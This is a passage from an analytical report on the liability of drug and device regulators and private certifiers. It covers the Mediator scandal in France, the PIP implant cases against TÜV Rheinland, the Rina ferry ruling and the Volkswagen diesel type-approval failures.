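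The FDA has since prioritised other work. In June 2026 it said it would stop requiring 510(k) submissions for thirteen categories of low-risk device, according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA to Drop 510(k) Requirements for Certain Low-Risk Devices*. The agency's latest agreement with industry on review fees aims for more consistent decisions rather than faster ones, as RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* explains. Demanding more clinical evidence would require reviewers to assess it, and in October the device centre was rebuilding its staff after job cuts the year before.

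*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. The agency has also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools. If the FDA used those two criteria to decide how much evidence to require, a risky device would face more scrutiny even if it closely resembled one already on sale.

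## The diet drug Mediator and the conviction of the French medicines agency

French courts examined how a certifier did its work, which American courts have rarely done, in the case of the diabetes drug Mediator. Doctors also prescribed it for weight loss, and it damaged some users' heart valves. The drug company Servier sold it in France from 1976 to 2009. Judges later held the state liable for leaving it on sale ten years too long, and in 2021 a criminal court convicted the national medicines agency of involuntary homicide. Servier still paid nearly all the compensation.

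### An appetite suppressant licensed for diabetes

Servier developed benfluorex, Mediator's active ingredient, while looking for drugs that suppress appetite as amphetamine does, but without its stimulant effects. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, a powerful appetite suppressant. It does the same with fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, which Servier sold openly for weight loss. At the recommended doses, all three drugs produced about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood, according to *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (2011), a report by Bensadon, Marie and Morelle for IGAS, the French government's health and social affairs inspectorate.

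Servier instead presented Mediator as a drug that acted on fats and sugars. The name of its active ingredient, benfluorex, conflicted with this description, because the World Health Organization reserves the ending "-orex" for appetite suppressants. Servier tried to get the name changed and failed. In July 1974 the health ministry licensed Mediator as an addition to diet, for people with high blood fats and for overweight people with diabetes. The inspectors called this incoherent, since the same ministry had treated benfluorex as an appetite suppressant in the dispute over its name. About a fifth of prescriptions were for uses outside the licence, mainly weight loss.

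### Fourteen years of warnings

In March 1995 an international study linked appetite suppressants, and fenfluramines in particular, to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and often fatal disease of the arteries in the lungs. The agency restricted the prescription of "all" appetite suppressants, but applied this only to drugs licensed as such, which excluded Mediator. The same year the health ministry banned benfluorex from medicines that pharmacists mix themselves, on the grounds that it was an appetite suppressant. Pharmacists could still sell Mediator, which contained benfluorex.

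The table follows the inspectors' account of the main warnings.

| Date | What the agency learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Fenfluramines can cause pulmonary hypertension | Restricted them, and opened an informal inquiry into Mediator |
| 1997–1998 | Senior doctors at the health insurer warned of misuse of Mediator | Suspended the fenfluramines in 1997 and made the Mediator inquiry official in 1998 |
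| February–June 1999 | One Mediator user had a damaged heart valve and another had pulmonary hypertension | Put Mediator under "other business" at a safety meeting on 7 July, with papers that omitted the valve case |
| 2003 | Spain reported a valve case, and Servier gave up its licences in Spain and Italy | Did not report this to its safety committees in those terms |
| 2005 | More cases had accumulated | Asked for further studies and changes to the product information |
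| 2007 | Its own safety commission called for a reassessment of risks and benefits | Dropped the blood-fat use and kept the diabetes use |
| 2009 | New studies linked Mediator to leaking heart valves | Suspended it from 30 November |

The agency's handling of the 1999 valve case is particularly hard to defend. A doctor in Marseille had reported the case, but the agency's safety unit downgraded the link with Mediator to "doubtful" without asking Marseille for the full file. The unit did mention the case in papers for the licensing commission, which met one day after the safety commission. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator that year.

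The agency also doubted that Mediator worked. In 1987 official policy already limited the drug to treating blood fats, but the authorities let Servier reapply for the diabetes use. The agency confirmed the restriction in 1995 and wrote it into the licence in April 1997, but cancelled the restriction that June. Servier kept offering new studies, and in 2001 the agency accepted the diabetes use again. The agency did not alert doctors when it removed the blood-fat use in 2007. The share of prescriptions outside the licence then rose to about 70 per cent, probably in part because many doctors kept prescribing Mediator for blood fats.

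The evidence that ended sales came largely from outside the agency. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, compared patients with unexplained valve disease with other patients. The agency took her work into account before suspending the drug, and Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) published it afterwards in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*. Servier supplied a trial that also linked the drug to valve damage. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports that 82 trial patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, another diabetes drug, had new or worse valve leakage, and that the odds were about three times higher with benfluorex. Most of the leaks were slight and none caused symptoms, so the trial is better evidence that the drug harms valves than of how many people it killed.

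### Estimating the deaths

A second inspectorate report, by IGAS (2011), estimated 500 to 2,000 deaths. Researchers could not count the deaths directly because valve disease has other causes, so they extrapolated from hospital records. Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu (2012) describe the method in *Letter to the Editor*, which critiques Fournier and Zureik's estimate of about 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths.

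The calculation starts with the number of admissions for leaking valves in a group of known users. It multiplies that number by the share attributable to the drug, the ratio of total consumption to the group's consumption, and a death rate. If there were 300 admissions, half of them due to the drug, and total consumption was ten times the group's, Mediator would have caused 1,500 admissions. If 40 per cent of those patients died, there would be 600 deaths. If the drug's share were two-thirds instead of half, there would be 800.

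Deltour and colleagues, who worked for Servier, rejected the conclusions. Servier's interest is obvious, but estimates of this kind do depend heavily on each multiplier. Fournier and Zureik thought their own figures might be too low.

### What the inspectors found at the agency

Bensadon and colleagues put most of the blame on Servier, which they said had "anaesthetised" the people responsible for medicines. They also found that the agency was overloaded, making about 80,000 decisions a year. Its committees sought scientific consensus before acting, so each new study gave them a reason to wait. The agency also shared information poorly internally. In 2006 its director signed a letter wrongly telling the national auditors that Mediator was no longer on sale.

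The burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted a drug withdrawn. Officials treated a licence almost as the company's right, and withdrawing it as breaking a promise. They readily accepted evidence of benefit but wanted near-certainty about harm. In July 2009 the safety commission chose to wait for the results of every planned study, though one would take at least another year. The inspectors wrote that the drug had been given the benefit of the doubt at the patient's expense.

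Conflicts of interest made this worse. Experts did not always declare their links to companies, and a representative of the industry's trade association sat on the agency's commissions. At least two of the agency's most senior officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving. The inspectors objected to the habit of working out expert opinions and decisions jointly with the industry, not to the agency's funding.

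The inspectors also said that fear of lawsuits from companies held the agency back. Certifiers usually lean towards refusal, but this can reverse once a drug is on sale, because a company that loses its licence knows what it has lost and can afford lawyers. In 1999 most of the patients whom Mediator was harming did not know it. The report is weaker evidence about the agency's other work, since the inspectors spent six weeks on a single drug and warned against generalising from it.

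### Why the state was liable for doing nothing

Under French administrative law, a public body can be at fault for failing to act as well as for acting (Revue générale du droit, *Section III*, 2020). The health code required the agency to reassess a medicine when new information cast doubt on it, and allowed it to suspend one that was harmful or did not work. The courts still had to decide how serious a failure had to be before the state owed damages.

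The Conseil d'État (2016), France's highest administrative court, held that any fault in using these powers was enough to establish liability, given the nature and purpose of the powers, so a patient did not have to prove gross negligence. In the United States, the discretionary function exception would probably have blocked the same claim, because deciding when to withdraw a drug involves weighing risks against benefits.

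The court held that the state's fault began on 7 July 1999, the date of the safety meeting. The patient had argued for 1995, but the judges said that the link between benfluorex and the fenfluramines was still poorly understood then, and that the authorities knew of no serious side effects from Mediator. This was generous to the state, since the agency had opened its 1995 inquiry because the drugs were chemically similar. The ruling also means that a company's concealment can protect the certifier as well as the company, because officials are at fault only for ignoring what they knew or should have known. A patient in another Conseil d'État case had taken Mediator in 1996 and 1997, before the period of fault began.

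On the same day, the Conseil d'État (2016) rejected a claim from a healthy former user who feared falling ill. Damages required a direct and certain harm, and the risk of pulmonary hypertension was very low. Of 303,336 people who took the drug in 2006, 99 had been hospitalized with the disease. The lower court in that case had also ruled that patients must sue the state, not the agency, because the agency's director made decisions about medicines in the state's name.

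The health minister won one important point, that the state can reduce what it owes by blaming a private company it merely supervises, though not by blaming a body that works closely with it to deliver a public service. The Conseil d'État sent the first case back to the appeal court to decide how much Servier's conduct should count. In 2017 that court reduced the state's share to 30 per cent. The patient who brought the case received nothing, because an expert found that Mediator had not harmed her, according to *Cour administrative d'appel de Paris, 04 août 2017* (2017), a summary by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP).

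### The criminal convictions

French criminal law exempts the state from prosecution but not a separate public body such as the medicines agency. Investigating judges sent the agency to trial alongside ten Servier companies and 14 individuals. On 29 March 2021 the Paris criminal court found the agency guilty of involuntary homicide and injuries through negligence. The court imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 for that offence and a further €78,000 for lesser ones, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The agency paid at once and did not appeal, according to ANSM's *Procès en appel du Médiator* (2023).

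According to DW's *French pharma giant found guilty over deadly diet pill* (2021), the court fined Servier €2.7 million for aggravated deception and involuntary homicide. It gave the company's former second-in-command, Jean-Philippe Seta, a suspended four-year sentence, and four other former executives and health experts suspended sentences for conflicts of interest. But it acquitted Servier of fraud, and ruled that prosecutors were too late to charge the company with obtaining the licence dishonestly.

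On appeal, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) convicted six Servier companies on both of those counts, finding that they had knowingly hidden the drug's appetite-suppressing effect since before it went on sale. It raised the fines to €9.2 million and ordered the companies to repay €415.6 million to health insurers, which had reimbursed patients for Mediator as if it were a metabolic treatment. Seta now had to serve one year of his four-year sentence at home with an electronic tag. Servier announced a further appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

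The agency was therefore both a victim of the deception and a culprit, whereas American prosecutors in the Boeing case treated the FAA only as a victim. The French outcome seems more accurate, because Servier's lies explain why the agency licensed Mediator but not why its staff left a valve case out of the papers in 1999. It is unclear whether a €303,000 fine changes how an agency behaves, since the money went from one public body to the Treasury. Prescrire (2021), an independent medical journal that had warned about Mediator, was among those to raise the question of deterrence.

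### Dividing the bill

In July 2011 Parliament created a route to compensation outside the courts. A patient applies to ONIAM, the national office for medical accidents, and a panel of experts decides whether Mediator caused the illness. If the panel finds that it did, Servier has three months to make an offer. A patient who gets no offer, or one that is too low, can ask ONIAM to pay instead, and ONIAM then recovers the money from Servier. As in the American vaccine programme, patients do not have to prove negligence, but under the French scheme the manufacturer pays.

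By 31 July 2026 the panel had examined 9,800 applications and accepted 3,997, or 41 per cent, according to Servier (2026). Including court cases and private settlements, the company had offered 4,549 patients a total of €293.4 million, an average of about €64,500 per patient, and had paid €261.6 million. The appeal court awarded the insurers far more than the patients had received in total.

Servier then tried to pass part of the cost to the state. It had paid €184 million to patients and social insurers by April 2021, and it claimed back 30 per cent, or €55.2 million, relying on the share fixed in 2017. A lower court agreed, but in July 2024 the Cour administrative d'appel de Paris (2024) overturned that decision, ruling that a company that deliberately commits an especially serious fault cannot demand money from the authorities for failing to stop it.

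The state's 30 per cent share therefore matters only when a patient sues the state directly. Someone with losses of €100,000 could recover €30,000 from the state, or the whole sum from Servier. Most patients had good reason to choose Servier, so the judgments cost the state little. The state also paid to run the expert panel, which the health ministry said cost €9.6 million.

### Reform, and the Depakine cases

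Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported that Xavier Bertrand, the health minister in 2011, promised to reverse the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that a drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. The agency took its present name, ANSM, in 2012. Neither the promise nor the new name shows that its decisions became more cautious. Testing that would require comparing how quickly it suspended suspect drugs, and how often it withheld useful ones, before and after the reform. Even then, the effect of the Mediator case would be hard to isolate, because the European Medicines Agency now assesses many new drugs for the whole EU.

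More caution over Mediator would have deprived patients of little, since the drug did almost nothing for diabetes and they had alternatives. The choice is harder with valproate, sold in France as Depakine, which controls epilepsy well but can cause malformations and developmental disorders in children exposed to it in the womb. In July 2020 an administrative court in Montreuil held the state liable to three families because the authorities had not ensured adequate warnings about the drug. That November investigating judges placed ANSM under formal investigation, a step short of trial, for involuntary homicide and injuries. State liability for a regulator's inaction therefore extended beyond Mediator to an effective drug. The families' complaint was about the warnings, which the authorities could have strengthened while leaving Depakine on sale.

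## PIP breast implants and the liability of private certifiers

In March 2010, the French medicines agency discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German company that PIP had chosen and paid, had certified the implants, which did not need the agency's approval. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

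### What TÜV Rheinland checked

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU safety requirements. A device with the mark can be sold in every EU country without needing approval from a national agency. Under the 1993 directive that governed implants, makers of the simplest devices could apply the mark on their own judgement. Makers of riskier devices first had to hire a notified body, which they could choose from any EU state. National agencies mostly dealt with problems after sale.

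TÜV examined PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for buying materials and for designing, making and testing implants. TÜV approved the system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, its highest risk class, PIP also needed a notified body to examine its design file. PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and TÜV issued the certificate 19 days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil claims.

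The design file described implants filled with Nusil, a medical silicone gel from an American supplier. TÜV did not test whether the implants leaving the factory contained it. A commercial court in Toulon later found that TÜV had never taken a sample from the production line and had told PIP's managers about its visits in advance. An auditor on such a visit could confirm that PIP had a sound procedure for ordering silicone without learning what its workers put in the implants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach.

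### The other gel

PIP had begun using a different gel in October 2002, 16 months before it sent TÜV the design file. It made this gel itself from cheaper industrial silicone. When TÜV announced an audit, employees hid the gel, and the company deleted purchases of the silicone from its computer records.

However, PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 the company bought none. That year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain Nusil, as many as in the previous three years combined. If each implant held 300 grams of gel, PIP would have needed about six tonnes.

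Reports of ruptured implants rose at the end of 2009, and the medicines agency found the unapproved gel when it inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. The implants could rupture early, and the gel could cause inflammation. The French health ministry and some foreign authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Estimates of the number of women worldwide with PIP implants range from about 300,000 to 400,000.

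In December 2013 a criminal court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and fined him €75,000. An appeal court upheld the convictions of PIP's managers in May 2016. The convictions did little for women who needed money for another operation, because PIP was bankrupt and its liability insurance covered only implants fitted in France. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-581/18* (2020), patients elsewhere could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit.

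### Schmitt and the German courts

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. To win under German law, she had to show that TÜV had broken either a contractual duty or a rule that protected people in her position. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

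In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations under the directive, including deciding whether the certificate should stand.

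The judges also held that notified bodies do their work to protect the people who use the devices, so a certifier could not say that it served only the manufacturer that had hired it. But national law determined whether a careless certifier had to compensate patients. EU law required only that a country treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and not make them practically impossible to win. Palmer and Campbell (2017) observed in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that this returned the question of direct liability to the national courts.

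Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) applied the EU court's reading. The German courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. A later case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), improved the position of German patients. It ruled that TÜV's contract with PIP gave patients no rights, but the judges accepted that the medical device rules existed partly to protect patients. A notified body that culpably broke those rules could therefore be liable to them even without a contract, though patients still had to prove that it had ignored signs of trouble.

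### The French courts

French courts were more favourable to patients, but took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges should have considered whether PIP's accounts would have shown TÜV that PIP was buying far too little Nusil.

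Two appeal courts then found against TÜV in 2021, in separate groups of claims. In the larger group, the court accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It confirmed a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in total, while medical experts assessed their losses. It rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that their implants were the model TÜV had certified. In Paris, the judges limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. That excluded several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in the case.

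In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding in the Aix case that TÜV had been at fault. Under the EU court's judgment, a notified body did not have to read business records unless it had evidence of a problem, but at PIP the evidence was in those records. The French judges could still find fault because TÜV's auditors had looked at the purchasing department. Some of the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The absence of any Nusil orders in 2004 was an obvious anomaly that should have prompted an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so such a visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking the supplier how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

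TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it looked, because PIP bought many materials for many products, including other silicones from the same supplier. An auditor would have had to identify the orders for one gel, work out how much the relevant implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that nobody does this without a reason for suspicion. It also said that PIP's rupture rate from 2002 to 2007, about 0.04 per cent, was in line with other manufacturers'. These arguments are somewhat convincing for a year in which purchases fell only slightly, but less so for 2004, when PIP bought none of the main ingredient and made 20,000 implants.

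The German and French results differ partly because the courts had different facts before them. French judges could use the auditors' statements and the purchasing data from the criminal investigation, while the German courts dismissed Schmitt's claim without any finding that TÜV had come across a warning sign.

The 2023 decision left open how much TÜV owed. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants that PIP sold from April 2001, although PIP did not start using the other gel until late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. The dates matter to individual women, as they did for Mediator's users, because an audit in November 2004 could not have protected someone who received her implants in 2003.

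### Should a certifier pay for a manufacturer's fraud?

TÜV's best argument is that it agreed to check procedures, not to insure against fraud. The November 2004 audit lasted three days. PIP made the implants, kept the profits and deliberately deceived TÜV. Because PIP is bankrupt, a certifier that shares responsibility may have to pay all the compensation. After the 2018 ruling, a lawyer for the victims calculated that €15,000 for each of 400,000 women would come to €6 billion, roughly three times TÜV Rheinland's annual revenue. Certifiers facing bills of that size would charge more and might turn away small or unfamiliar manufacturers, including some with good devices.

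Patients cannot inspect an implant, and surgeons cannot analyse its gel without destroying it. They rely on the CE mark because they have no practical alternative, with no say in which notified body the manufacturer hires. Unlike the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX, TÜV's auditors did not work for the manufacturer, but the manufacturer still paid their company. If certifiers never had to compensate patients, they would lose little by being careless as long as they kept their clients and their designation.

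On the facts at PIP, the patients' argument is stronger. The Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability because the auditors had missed a specific discrepancy in records they had checked, not merely because PIP had committed fraud. If PIP had also forged its Nusil orders, TÜV would probably have had a good defence. This limit on liability protects careful certifiers, but victims of a more thorough fraud may recover less.

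The ruling also creates an unwelcome incentive for certifiers to avoid purchasing records. TÜV was liable partly because its auditors had looked at the purchasing department, so a certifier that had not looked might have been safer in court. Verbruggen's research suggested that food and factory auditors are in a similar position. Requiring certifiers to check purchases would remove this incentive.

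### Rina and a ferry certified for Panama

Some private certifiers work on behalf of governments, and one of them, Rina, tried to claim a government's immunity. Rina is a ship classification society in Genoa. A shipowner hires such a society to confirm that a vessel meets the society's technical rules. The ship also needs safety certificates from its flag state, the country where it is registered, which often leaves the inspections to the same society. Rina did both jobs for the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a former Italian ferry that flew Panama's flag. The ferry sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing 1,097 people, according to the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment No 28180-20* (2020).

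Survivors and relatives sued Rina in Genoa. The company answered that it had certified the ship for Panama and that Italian courts could not judge the acts of a foreign state. International law protects states from each other's courts only for acts that use sovereign power, so a state that buys office furniture, for example, can usually be sued over the bill.

The Genoa court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a private certifier could rely on this protection. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA, Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (2020), the Court of Justice held that acting for a state, or for a public purpose such as passenger safety, was not enough. Rina would have needed to use powers that private parties do not have under ordinary law.

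Several facts suggested that it had not. The shipowner paid Rina under an ordinary commercial contract. Rina checked whether the ship met the requirements, while Panama kept the power to choose and interpret them. Rina could withdraw a certificate, and the ship might then be unable to sail, but the law imposed that consequence. Under the international convention on safety at sea, Panama also remained responsible for ensuring thorough inspections. The judges found support in a later EU directive on ship inspection, which describes immunity as an inseparable part of a state's sovereignty that it cannot delegate. They left the final assessment of Rina's role to the Italian courts. Later in 2020, Italy's Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed in Italy instead of Panama, according to Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules*.

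This reasoning resembles the American test in *Berkovitz*, under which an official who only has to follow a rule has no discretion for immunity to protect. The FAA can claim immunity for choosing to rely on private delegates, but under the EU judgment, a private company like Rina that does technical checks for a government can be sued for its own carelessness, whatever protection the government has.

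The Genoa court ruled against Rina in September 2026. inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026) gives this account of the sinking. Fire broke out in a trailer full of luggage on the vehicle deck. The water the crew used to fight it drained poorly, and the ship began to lean to starboard. The captain filled port-side ballast tanks to level it. Once full, the tanks overflowed through vents that opened onto the vehicle deck, whereas most ships' vents empty into the sea. The extra water helped capsize the ferry.

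The judge found that Rina had never properly drawn attention to these vents, and that the ship's emergency instructions were in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read. Rina argued that the captain's mistake was so exceptional that it broke the causal link between Rina's work and the deaths. The judge disagreed, holding that Rina's omissions had caused the mistake, and called its negligence the main cause of the sinking. By contrast, in the *Nicholas H*, the English case about lost cargo, the judges had treated the surveyor's role as secondary to the shipowner's.

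Rina strongly disputes the ruling. It says that two technical inquiries and several criminal and administrative proceedings traced the disaster to the shipowner and captain and assigned Rina no responsibility. The judge relied on a 687-page report by three court-appointed experts, which listed 22 other failings.

The court ordered Rina to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives, who had asked for €300 million, according to Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026). Relatives who had received nothing before were to get €100,000 to €150,000 each. Some women had already accepted compensation in Egypt under rules that gave them half as much as men, and Rina had to make up the difference. Moizo and Sansa (2026) reported in *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* that Rina had still not paid in late November.

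In both cases, people from other countries could sue a certifier in Europe over harm suffered elsewhere. Women from Colombia and Venezuela joined the French claims against TÜV, and Egyptian families won their case in Genoa. Families of passengers who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight could not sue the FAA in this way.

### Stricter rules and fewer notified bodies

The EU tightened its rules long before the French courts concluded the litigation against TÜV. In 2013 the European Commission urged notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and teams of national and Commission experts began jointly assessing these bodies. A new medical device regulation followed in 2017 and took full effect in May 2021.

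Several of its rules address what went wrong at PIP.

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of riskier devices at least once every five years, and test samples of the product or of material from the production process.
- For class III devices, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes. TÜV had argued that it had no duty to make this comparison at PIP.
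- Manufacturers cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that a body refused or that they withdrew. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier.
- National authorities can designate a notified body only after a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other EU states.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, although experiments with inspectors in other industries suggest that this encourages leniency. TÜV Rheinland stayed in the business and won designation under the new regulation. After the 2023 rulings, Prescrire welcomed the stronger powers of notified bodies but expected these powers to take years to have an effect.

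The stricter regime soon ran short of certifiers. About 80 notified bodies had handled medical devices under the old rules. Each had to apply for a new designation, and some stopped certifying devices or merged. Only about 20 had a designation when the regulation took full effect in 2021, rising to about 50 by 2025. They had to do more work on each device and also reassess devices already on sale, because the old certificates were due to expire. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. An assessment often took more than a year.

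Some manufacturers decided that a new certificate was not worth the cost, especially for products that sold in small numbers. Children's heart specialists warned that they were losing catheters used to treat newborns with heart defects. Losing a device this way can do the same harm as a certifier wrongly refusing to approve it. The harm is easier to see than the harm from most approval delays, because the surgeon knows which device is missing and which child needs it.

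In March 2023 the EU allowed manufacturers that had applied for new certificates and met other conditions to keep selling older devices for longer, until the end of 2027 for the riskiest types and the end of 2028 for the rest. This reduced the risk of shortages but extended the sale of devices under certificates from the system that had failed to stop PIP. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the regulation itself, partly so that certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years.

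## Diesel cars and national type approval in Europe

Like PIP, carmakers in the EU can choose their certifier, but the certifiers are national authorities, not private companies. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. The European authorities that had approved the cars faced parliamentary inquiries and some lawsuits, but no court appears to have made any of them compensate a buyer.

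### One approval for the whole EU

A new car model needs type approval before anyone can sell it in the EU. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any member state and supplies a technical file and a representative car. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, carries out the tests or watches the manufacturer do so. If the car passes, the authority approves the type, and the other member states must accept that approval. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with each car, stating that it matches the approved type.

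Germany's type-approval authority is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), an agency of the transport ministry. Some of Volkswagen's brands instead got approvals from Spain, Luxembourg and Britain, which was then in the EU. Only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it.

Until 2017 the emissions test took place entirely in a laboratory. A driver ran the car on rollers for just under 20 minutes, following a published pattern of speeds and covering 11 kilometres. The room temperature was between 20 and 30°C. Every manufacturer knew these conditions in advance.

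### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

The test measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. EU rules limited new types of diesel car to 180 milligrams per kilometre from 2009 and 80 from 2014. Engineers can reduce NOx by feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine or by treating the exhaust with a urea solution. But the first method can foul the engine with soot, and the second uses a fluid that the owner has to top up.

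A defeat device makes a car's emissions controls work less well in ordinary driving. An EU regulation of 2007 banned such devices, with exceptions that included protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen's software used speed, steering and other readings to recognise the laboratory test, and ran the controls fully only during it. Many manufacturers used a less blatant method called a temperature window, in which the controls worked fully in a range that included the laboratory's temperature and weakened outside it. The manufacturers said this protected the engine.

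In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars sold in America. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which had commissioned those tests, also found that 15 diesel cars built to the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre averaged about seven times that amount on the road.

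A high ratio of road emissions to the legal limit shows that type approval was a poor guide to how much a car polluted, but it does not prove that the manufacturer cheated, because European law applied the limit only to the laboratory test. In 2017 Anenberg and colleagues estimated that excess NOx from diesel vehicles, including lorries and buses, had caused about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. Nobody can identify the people who died because of these emissions, so most of the lawsuits came from car owners who said they had overpaid.

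### Discovery in the United States

The ICCT had expected the American cars to be clean, since the American limit was much stricter, and hoped to use the results to press for better cars in Europe. When the results came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency and California's air regulator asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested updated cars and still found too much NOx. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and the company confessed.

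American regulators had some advantages over the KBA. They required manufacturers to disclose and justify every device that altered the emission controls, which EU rules did not fully require until 2016. They also had their own laboratories, tested cars already in use, and had seen this kind of cheating before. In 1998 the federal agency reached a settlement of about $1 billion with makers of lorry engines over software that reduced emission controls on the motorway. Most of those makers were American, which weakens the suspicion that American officials caught Volkswagen only because it was foreign.

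Germany's KBA told the European Parliament's inquiry that it did not independently check cars in production or road-test cars in use, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016). The Dutch authority said the same. Luxembourg's authority told the inquiry that it mainly checked paper test reports from carmakers.

### What the European authorities knew

The authorities could see that something was wrong without knowing about Volkswagen's software. The European Commission's own research centre tested diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment and reported in 2011 that they exceeded the NOx limit by two to four times. The European Parliament's *Committee report tabled for plenary, single reading* (2017) noted large discrepancies for most diesel cars. According to L24, a Lithuanian news site, members of the Parliament concluded that the Commission and national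 governments had known of the gap for more than a decade and had failed to act properly on it. No national authority had suspected or searched for defeat devices.

The authorities had one reasonable excuse. A car could legally exceed the limit outside the laboratory, so a road test alone would not have justified refusing approval. But it would have given officials a reason to ask how the controls worked, and a 2008 regulation already required manufacturers to explain how exhaust recirculation behaved at low temperatures. The Commission shared the blame because it kept the old test while its own scientists were reporting that the test did not work.

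The German parliament held its own inquiry, which ended in 2017. Members from the governing parties found no serious failure by ministers or officials, while the opposition accused the government of ignoring warnings to protect the industry. Germany had an obvious interest in Volkswagen's success, since the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the company's votes and hundreds of thousands of Germans work in the car industry. The KBA, an agency under the transport ministry, had little to gain from accusing the country's largest manufacturer, though this does not prove that anyone told it to overlook violations.

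Governments were more willing to accuse each other's manufacturers than their own. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat models reduced their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the laboratory test lasts. Italy had approved the cars, and its transport ministry rejected the accusation. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so it complained to the European Commission.

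Competition for fees may have made authorities more lenient. Manufacturers pay for approvals and can take their next model to another authority if one is slow or demanding, which gives authorities the same kind of incentive that notified bodies have. Luxembourg has no car factories to protect, but Transport & Environment calculated that its authority could review a test report about every 17 minutes. That speed would appeal to manufacturers, but it doesn't show that Luxembourg approved cars that others would have refused. The KBA missed the same software, so the weak test probably mattered more than competition.

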